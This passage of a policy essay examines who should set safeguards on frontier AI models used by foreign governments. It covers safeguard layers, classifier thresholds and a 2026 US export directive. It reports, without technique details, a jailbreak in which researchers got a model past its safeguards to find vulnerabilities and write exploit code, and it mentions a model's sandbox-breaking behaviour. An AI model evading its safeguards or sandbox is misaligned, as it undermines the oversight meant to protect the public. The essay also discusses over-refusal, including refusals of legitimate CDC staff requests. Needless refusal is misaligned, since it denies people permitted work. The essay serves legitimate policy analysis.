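# Who should decide the safeguards on frontier AI models available to foreign governments

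## What safeguards are and who can change them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, also add safeguards, which limit what a model will do or who may use it for what. Most developers are subject to US or Chinese law. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, noted in its policy statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that few other countries could build a frontier model of their own. The rest import them, so a ministry that uses an imported model also gets the refusals, filters and access rules that people in another country chose.

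Developers, the states that export frontier AI models and the states that import them disagree about who should decide the safeguards. Much of the disagreement depends on technical facts about what the safeguards are and who can change them.

### The layers

Developers layer several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The layers, ordered from the model itself outward, are trained refusals, classifiers, system instructions, usage rules, account monitoring and access tiers.

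Trained refusals are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and no setting can then turn the refusal off. Removing it requires further training, which requires access to the parameters. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it trains for in its *Model Spec* (2025), but says its models do not yet fully match it. The document opens with red-line principles, which are limits that a developer says no customer, including a government, can have removed. OpenAI's principles cover weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance, among other things.

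A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). A request that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can retrain it without changing anything else. Anthropic had a new cybersecurity classifier ready within about three weeks of the launch.

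System instructions are text that reaches the model before the user's request and sets how it should behave. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nothing overrides them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the instructions of the customer who builds a product on the model (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those of the person typing, and finally a large set of defaults that almost anything can override. A tax authority that builds an advice service writes at the customer's level. It can confine the service to tax questions or rule out whole subjects, but it cannot lift a hard rule, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* says neither customers nor users can override. So a government can tighten the safeguards more or less at will, but can loosen them only where OpenAI allows it.

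Usage rules are contract terms that bind people but don't change the model itself. They can still influence how the model is developed. Anthropic, for example, tests Claude's behaviour against its Usage Policy, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. The developer writes the rules, but a customer as large as a government may be able to negotiate them.

Account monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, after the fact. It catches attacks that a classifier reading one request at a time will miss, such as one split into innocent-looking pieces and spread over several accounts. But monitoring needs records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on that model and others of similar strength, which many regulated customers found hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, in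 which the customer keeps the logs and encryption keys in its own cloud account and has its own staff review the alerts, while Anthropic runs the automated detection. The scheme starts in phases in autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. OpenAI previewed a system with a similar aim in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and early customers are testing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A government that signs up for Anthropic's arrangement gains considerable say over who reads its officials' requests, but none over what counts as suspicious. Anthropic also states that the options leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

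Access tiers are levels of service, each with its own safeguards, that are open only to approved users. The developer sets the conditions and vets applicants, sometimes with its home government's involvement.

### What changes when the model runs at home

A foreign government can use a model in roughly three ways. It can send requests to the developer's ordinary service, have the developer run the model in a data centre in the government's country, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. The table shows who is technically able to change each layer in each case, whatever the contract permits.

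| Safeguard | Developer's service | Data centre at home, run by the developer | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer | Importing state, by further training |
| Classifiers | Developer | Developer | Importing state, which can replace them or run none |
| System instructions | Developer for the hard rules, importing state below them | Developer for the hard rules, importing state below them | Importing state |
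| Usage rules | Developer, subject to bargaining | Developer, subject to bargaining | Developer writes the licence but cannot enforce it by technical means |
| Account monitoring | Developer; the customer may hold the logs | Developer; the logs may stay in the country | Importing state, if it monitors at all |
| Access tiers | Developer | Developer | Importing state, for its own copies |

The two middle columns are nearly the same, which matters to governments that pay for a data centre in the hope of controlling the model. Under its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers to help build data centres abroad, in coordination with the US government. *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first such project, in Abu Dhabi. In its security terms for the programme, OpenAI states that no person or organisation gets access to its models without its direct approval. It also reviews the risks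 of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations.

There is some room for local adaptation, which the industry calls localization. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI says localization may affect language and tone but may not alter the substance or balance of the facts. Local law can go further and require OpenAI to omit information, in which case OpenAI promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. An importing state can therefore add restrictions through legislation, but this gives it no way to remove OpenAI's own.

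*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), examined the flagship sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's offers may widen local access to advanced models but do not let the customer inspect or modify the underlying system. In the lightest cloud offerings, the American company still runs the cloud but gives the customer controls over its data. Microsoft, for example, lets customers use encryption keys that it does not hold. In a stronger version, a local firm runs the cloud, as the French company S3NS does with Google's technology, which is meant to put the data beyond the reach of American legal demands. These are real gains in control over who can read the data and which courts can ask for it, but a model inside such a cloud can still refuse everything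 it refused before.

Sealed installations do not fit neatly into the table. Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, announced that Google offers its closed Gemini models on Google-supplied hardware with no internet connection. Early adopters of Gemini on Google's on-premises system include several Singaporean government agencies, according to SC Media. In *Sovereign Cloud*, Google Cloud promises that the company cannot shut the sealed version down remotely. If that holds, Google presumably cannot monitor accounts or replace a classifier remotely either, so it loses some of its control. But the customer does not gain all of that control, because Gemini keeps the refusals that Google trained into it. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected such systems are in practice.

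Even a developer's own government may not control a model's safeguards. OpenAI writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its account of a contract with the US military, that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack". It serves the department only through the cloud, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved, and says it is not supplying models with the "guardrails off". A foreign ministry with less leverage has little reason to expect better terms.

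Once a government has downloaded a model's weights, it can retrain the model to remove refusals or add its own, and the developer can't update or recall that copy. The same company may offer both downloadable models and models it continues to control. OpenAI, for example, announced in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it had decided to include its open-weight models in OpenAI for Countries.

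### Three decisions that people run together

A dispute over "access to frontier AI" may be about who gets the model, which safeguards it comes with, or who may change those safeguards later. A party can get what it wants on one of these decisions but not on the others.

On the day it released Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. The two are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, but Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. By Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform effectively the same. The public and restricted products therefore differ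 in their safeguards and in who is exempt from them. Safeguards can also be removed separately. Anthropic planned to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

In June 2026, the US government took over the decision about who gets the model when it briefly applied export controls to both versions. It had learned of a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Foreign users also have less access to the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations can use Mythos 5.1 so far, and Anthropic is coordinating with the US government on widening access to partners in the US and abroad.

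The power to change safeguards after release gets the least attention, although Anthropic used it repeatedly within three months. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic first hid from users the limits it had put on Fable 5's help with AI development, then made them visible after an outcry. At the end of June, it worked with the US government to tighten the cybersecurity classifier. It loosened the biology classifier in August, and in September it let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. A foreign agency that tested Fable 5 in its first week and approved it would have been relying on rather different safeguards by the autumn.

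### Where to set a classifier

Every classifier has a threshold, a level of estimated risk above which it blocks a request. No threshold perfectly separates harmful requests from the rest, because someone with a legitimate purpose can use the same words as someone who intends harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

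A hypothetical example illustrates this choice. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 999,000. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of everything it blocks is harmless (19,980 out of 20,970). Even a good classifier can block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare, because a small error rate on a very large group can produce more blocks than a high success rate on a small one.

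Now move the threshold. The figures for the looser and stricter settings are equally invented.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 950 | 50 | 4,995 |
| Middle (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2%) | 990 | 10 | 19,980 |
| Stricter (catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 999 | 1 | 49,950 |

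Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each harmful request stopped. This benefits possible victims of an attack but hurts users with harmless requests, such as a nurse asking about a toxin or a ministry programmer whose debugging looks like hacking. Moving from the middle setting to the looser one allows 14,985 more harmless requests and 40 more harmful ones, or about 375 harmless requests for each harmful one. Those users then benefit, while possible victims face more risk.

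If *H* is the damage from one harmful request that gets through, and *C* is the damage from one false positive (a harmless request that the classifier blocks), the best setting is the one that minimises *H* × (harmful let through) + *C* × (harmless blocked). The looser setting is best when *H* is 100 times *C*, the middle one at 1,000 times, and the stricter one at 10,000 times. Two governments could agree on every number in the table and still want different thresholds, because one fears attacks on its power grid and the other has a shortage of doctors.

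Who the users are also matters. Suppose the million requests come from vetted professionals and only 10 are harmful. At the middle setting, the classifier now blocks about 2,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, compared with about 20 before. The same threshold adds much less safety when the users are mostly trustworthy, which is the basic argument for access tiers.

In Anthropic's system, a false positive does less harm than an outright refusal would, because the user still gets an answer from the weaker model. It still does some harm, which Anthropic's reports show both increasing and decreasing as the safeguards changed. The June classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless coding requests. The August revision reduced how often biology requests fell back to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's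 tests, mostly benefiting patients, students and clinicians. It still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from professional drug developers. The September change reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% for users of Anthropic's coding tool.

Those last two improvements took more than changing a threshold. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch and retrained it to draw finer distinctions. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. For cybersecurity, part of the drop came from reclassifying the search for vulnerabilities as permitted work, which was a judgement about what counts as harmful, a question that better engineering cannot settle.

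Someone has to make that judgement, and weigh *H* against *C*, for users outside the model's country of origin. It could be the developer, which operates the safeguards; the exporting state, whose law governs the developer; the importing state, whose government and residents use the model; or several of these jointly.

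## How a safeguard dispute cut off foreign users in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic by deciding that foreigners should not use Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards Anthropic had given it. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the model off for everyone for more than two weeks. It then worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which applied to users in every country.

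Anthropic has released four models under the name "Mythos", and foreigners' access has varied by model, but press reports of the affair often give only the name.

| Restricted model | Released in 2026 | Public version of the same model | Named in the June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | None | No |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable 5 | Yes, with Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Not yet released |
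| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Not yet released |

### A restricted model and a White House objection

Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026), it feared that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, gave this fear some support. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The same skill is useful for defence, and by May Anthropic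 and its first partners said they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

Anthropic soon wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported that an unnamed administration official said on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House was worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "Compute is not a constraint" and said the company was talking to the government about bringing more parties in.

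On 2 June, Anthropic went well beyond the disputed plan. It offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, provided each met its security requirements, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026). CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, listed Australia, Canada, France and Germany among the countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to include foreign organisations in later expansions too. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it also offered the European Union access, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

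Up to this point, the White House had objected but, as far as is known, had not required anything. Its executive order of 2 June, the day of the expansion, only invited developers to submit models for government testing before release. Anthropic could still negotiate over who got access.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

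Within days, researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. The administration decided to act after talks with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

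At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that immediately required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and made no exception for allies. The department used export-control powers that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, it had never before applied to an AI model or to access to one.

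The directive applied to users by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. A payment card or internet address might suggest where a person is, but the directive also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in California. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, and left its other models running.

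Even parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, according to a Nextgov/FCW report relayed by GovConWire. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### Two accounts of the risk

The government did not explain its concern in detail to Anthropic or the public, so its reasoning must be inferred from the legal grounds in the letter and officials' remarks. The letter cites an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, which include China and Russia. The jailbreak mattered on this view because, according to Mayer Brown's summary of press reports, it might unlock the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities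 and writing working code to exploit them.

This worry is understandable, since only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considers too dangerous for general release. Someone may worry even without proof that a jailbreak has caused harm, because one gap found three days after launch is a reason to suspect others.

Anthropic replied that this gap did not lead to anything dangerous. In its first statement, it said that it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It gave a fuller account on 30 June, after more than two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

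Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no ability unique to its strongest model. By this account, the Amazon researchers had got no further than the safety margin.

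These tests are the best public evidence on the question, and they make the government's response look disproportionate. If a Chinese model can produce the same results, barring foreigners from Fable 5 does little to keep those results from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a hostile state might obtain more by working on the same weakness for months.

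The government's testers seem to have been less alarmed than its lawyers. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This claim also comes from Anthropic, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have an important gap. Neither side could show that the other had misjudged this jailbreak, because they had no shared measure of how severe a jailbreak is.

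There is also a political explanation. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Washington was making a public example of Anthropic. The feud may well have made the government quicker to act, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June at the administration's request. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request.

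### What allies could and could not get

Being an American ally made no difference to a country's access. On 16 June, the *New York Post* reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026), an unnamed administration official told the paper that an exemption would be "completely illogical". The same day, Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that White House officials put the chances of an exemption at zero. A day later, Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) treated the refusal as settled.

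Britain may never have made a formal request. Starmer's spokesperson told Politico that it had not, according to vc.ru, but *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) still described Britain and the EU as lobbying for exemptions on 22 June. Neither Britain nor any other ally is known to have received an exemption while the controls lasted.

The official's remark makes some sense for Fable 5. If hostile intelligence services could get past its safeguards, reopening a public service to the whole of Britain would have given them easy access. The remark makes less sense for Mythos 5, because Anthropic vets each organisation that uses it, and least sense for a body like AISI, which had helped to test the safeguards.

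At Evian, European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies. They did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive, though officials suggested a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, but his government kept the controls in place for almost two more weeks.

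The European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The EU had a specific grievance because Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join Project Glasswing before the directive, and ENISA learned soon afterwards that it would not get access. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had access, The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports.

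Dragos and Cisco had kept access to Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name. So the directive, as Anthropic described it, required the company to withdraw the EU's invitation if it was for Mythos 5, but not if it was for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not explain how it was deciding who kept access. The Next Web observed that including American firms and excluding a European agency followed the outline of the export rule anyway. A developer under pressure from its own government may apply that government's preferences more widely than the law requires.

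### The settlement

Talks began in Washington within days. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei, who had poor relations with the administration, stayed in the background. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

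On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) and Chatham House report that these partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Germany's cybersecurity agency therefore had no access to Mythos 5, even though a German engineer at an American partner bank could use it.

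Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter, so for four days the government allowed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and blocked Fable 5, which had more. Limiting who can use a model is also a safeguard, and officials could rely on a list of approved users for Mythos 5. Because Fable 5 was open to anyone, they had to rely on the classifier, which they doubted.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Harris and Cho give the same dates in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with the tightened cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier misses the technique from the Amazon report in less than 1% of cases, and that the model may then give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

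Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can work out how many it blocks for each harmful request it stops. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found Fable 5 too restrictive before the suspension. By Anthropic's own account, the safety benefit was small, because the technique exposed nothing that weaker models could not do. The main benefit to users was probably that they got the model back. That is partly inference, because Wingrove and Metz could not establish exactly what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

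The new classifier's drawbacks also affected programmers outside the United States, but no published account of the talks mentions a foreign government taking part. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for tests. It promised foreign governments nothing comparable, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. Britain had a minor role in June's launch because AISI had helped test the original safeguards in the spring, but it had no visible role in the revision three weeks later.

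False positives have since fallen as Anthropic has refined its classifiers. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Which foreign governments have access now

When the controls ended, foreign users regained access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government on admitting its international partners. From July onwards, foreign agencies were therefore waiting for Anthropic and the US government to agree on their access, even though the formal restriction had ended.

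NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July with this still unresolved, though the subject hardly appeared on the official agenda. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the allies as frustrated that Washington decided who could use the most capable models for cyber defence. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt, and that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

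Access has widened since then, mostly for companies. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and announced plans to expand its programme for vetting security teams, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through that programme, and their tier determines which security tasks they may carry out. Applicants need not be American. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026), Data Ingenious, an email software company in Jaipur, announced in November that it had been admitted. The company did not disclose its tier.

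The public record is less complete for governments. By the end of November 2026, it showed three foreign public bodies with some form of access to a model in the Mythos 5 series or its predecessor: AISI in Britain, ENISA in the EU and CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team.

Britain's access has been the least steady. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, which the *Financial Times* called a first for a major model. Anthropic said that only organisations based in the United States could use it initially, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this. Later that month, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI,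 Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. In November, AISI was again among the pre-release testers for Anthropic's next launch, the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But if the White House request still stands, AISI can test new American models only after the US government has seen them. Pre-release testing is also a narrower form of access than letting a government's network defenders use the model every day.

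ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, had replaced it as Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. Australia's access is less clear. The June directive shut out its security agencies, and in November the American congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that Australia and other close intelligence partners should get priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. She did not say whether the agencies had since gained access.

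CERT-In received a Mythos model in the autumn, according to an unnamed senior official quoted in The Indian Express (*Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The official did not specify the version. The agency uses the model only for small, controlled experiments, and its staff are reluctant to send sensitive government data to a powerful model on servers that India does not control. American agencies have less reason to hesitate. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams across the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). These teams can run it in a part of Amazon's cloud built for the US government.

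## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

When the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026, it could forbid the model but needed Anthropic to repair it. People who want developers to decide the safeguards can start from this dependence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer knows the model best, because it trained the model and tested where it fails.
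2. The developer can change safeguards fastest. Anthropic revised its classifiers three times between June and September 2026, while a law can take years to amend.
3. The developer answers for misuse, to its customers, to the press and sometimes in court.
4. The developer can hold one minimum for every customer, so governments cannot bargain protections away one by one.

Therefore the developer should set the safeguards, or at least the minimum below which no customer can go.

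The first two premises support the conclusion less than they seem to, because knowing a model well does not settle how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop one attack. A surgeon usually knows the risks of an operation better than the patient, but still needs the patient's consent. The developer's expertise makes it a good adviser to whoever decides. The third premise is weak abroad, because someone harmed by a foreign ministry's use of an American model cannot vote the company's managers out and would probably struggle to sue them.

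The case therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which gives the developer a role that no importing state could fill alone. Anyone can check this premise against what developers do.

### OpenAI's minimum for every country

OpenAI's localization policy of 6 February 2026 contains the most explicit promise of this kind. Only the first of its two sets of commitments covers every deployment, including those for governments under OpenAI for Countries.

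| Commitment | All deployments | OpenAI's own consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| No enabling of severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Promised | Promised |
| No use for manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, or eroding people's autonomy or part in civic life | Promised | Promised |
| Protection of individuals' privacy when they use AI | Promised | Promised |
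| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Not promised | Promised |
| Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Not promised | Promised |
| Disclosure to the user of anything omitted because of local law, or added | Not promised | Promised |

The first three rows are the red-line principles, which would apply if a government asked OpenAI for a model to help it persecute a minority. The last three cover products that OpenAI supplies directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT.

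Suppose a country's law forbids publishing details of a pending trial. Under the disclosure promise, a user there who asks ChatGPT about the trial at least learns that information has been left out and can look for it elsewhere. But if the country's justice ministry builds its own legal assistant on OpenAI's model, the policy doesn't promise the assistant's users either that disclosure or a balanced account of the facts. The ban on manipulation presumably rules out crude propaganda but might allow subtler bias. It is also unclear whether these promises cover the Estonian school pilot, since the students use a version of ChatGPT made for educational institutions.

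The only safeguards OpenAI applies everywhere are bans on a short list of grave abuses. Its commitments on honesty and disclosure, which matter more in everyday use, are weakest where a government runs the service.

OpenAI also decides which models a country can have. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, aiming for ten national or regional projects in a first phase (OpenAI, 2025). It offered partner countries data centres and a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, and in return they would invest in Stargate, its US data-centre project. Ten days later it published a security paper for the programme with three guiding principles: to maintain its technological lead, to build an international coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI says it consults US officials, including those who oversee export controls, so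 that its foreign partnerships comply with their requirements.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for models with dangerous capabilities, to judge whether a model is too risky for a particular place. It doesn't list the places it has in mind or let the host country appeal. A government may therefore pay for a data centre under one set of limits and later learn that the newest model will not run there.

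### What developers allow governments to do

The rules for government customers are often looser than those for the public. Anthropic's are unusually well documented because its dispute with the Pentagon went to court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already had fewer restrictions in January 2026 than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

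The Pentagon also used separate models, called Claude Gov. Their monitoring system scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Giving an agency its own version has practical advantages. In 2025, the commercial model refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's work. A developer is well placed to fix false positives like these.

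OpenAI published its own rules for government customers on 8 July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or public oversight. It does not exclude offensive military operations, and after closer review it allows some work on choosing targets.

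OpenAI's July principles are less restrictive than the rules it announced with its Pentagon contract in February. In the contract, OpenAI ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the principles, it objects to systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but says a human need not approve every action. A commander could perhaps comply by setting the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance. OpenAI says its approach evolved because of changes in AI, its safeguards and the threats countries face.

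The limits on surveillance may not protect foreigners from American agencies. OpenAI's localization policy includes "mass surveillance" among the harms it will not enable anywhere. Three weeks later, its Pentagon contract ruled out mass *domestic* surveillance, and OpenAI then added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI (2026) also used the narrower term in a statement included in a June Amnesty International document. The July principles extend the domestic limit to any government that watches people within its own jurisdiction. That would protect a German from mass surveillance by the German government, but not by an American agency. Anthropic's limit protects only Americans. OpenAI's broader red line may still apply to its model, since a contract that doesn't mention foreigners doesn't thereby permit spying on them. But in their dealings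 with the Pentagon, both companies wrote in protection for their own country's residents only.

Google gives itself more discretion. In February 2025, it dropped its AI Principles' pledges not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lets the company make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. A government would have a good chance of arguing that its use meets that test, though Google would still decide.

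The French developer Mistral gives up the decision for many of its models by publishing them under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use them. A defence ministry can download such a model and use it for targeting or surveillance without asking Mistral. Any usage rules Mistral sets for its hosted services do not apply to that copy.

A government that dislikes one developer's minimum safeguards can look for another developer. OpenAI seems aware of this problem, since it asked the Pentagon to offer the same contract terms to all AI companies. If every company accepted them, the terms would work as a common minimum, though OpenAI negotiated them with only the US government.

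### The Pentagon dispute

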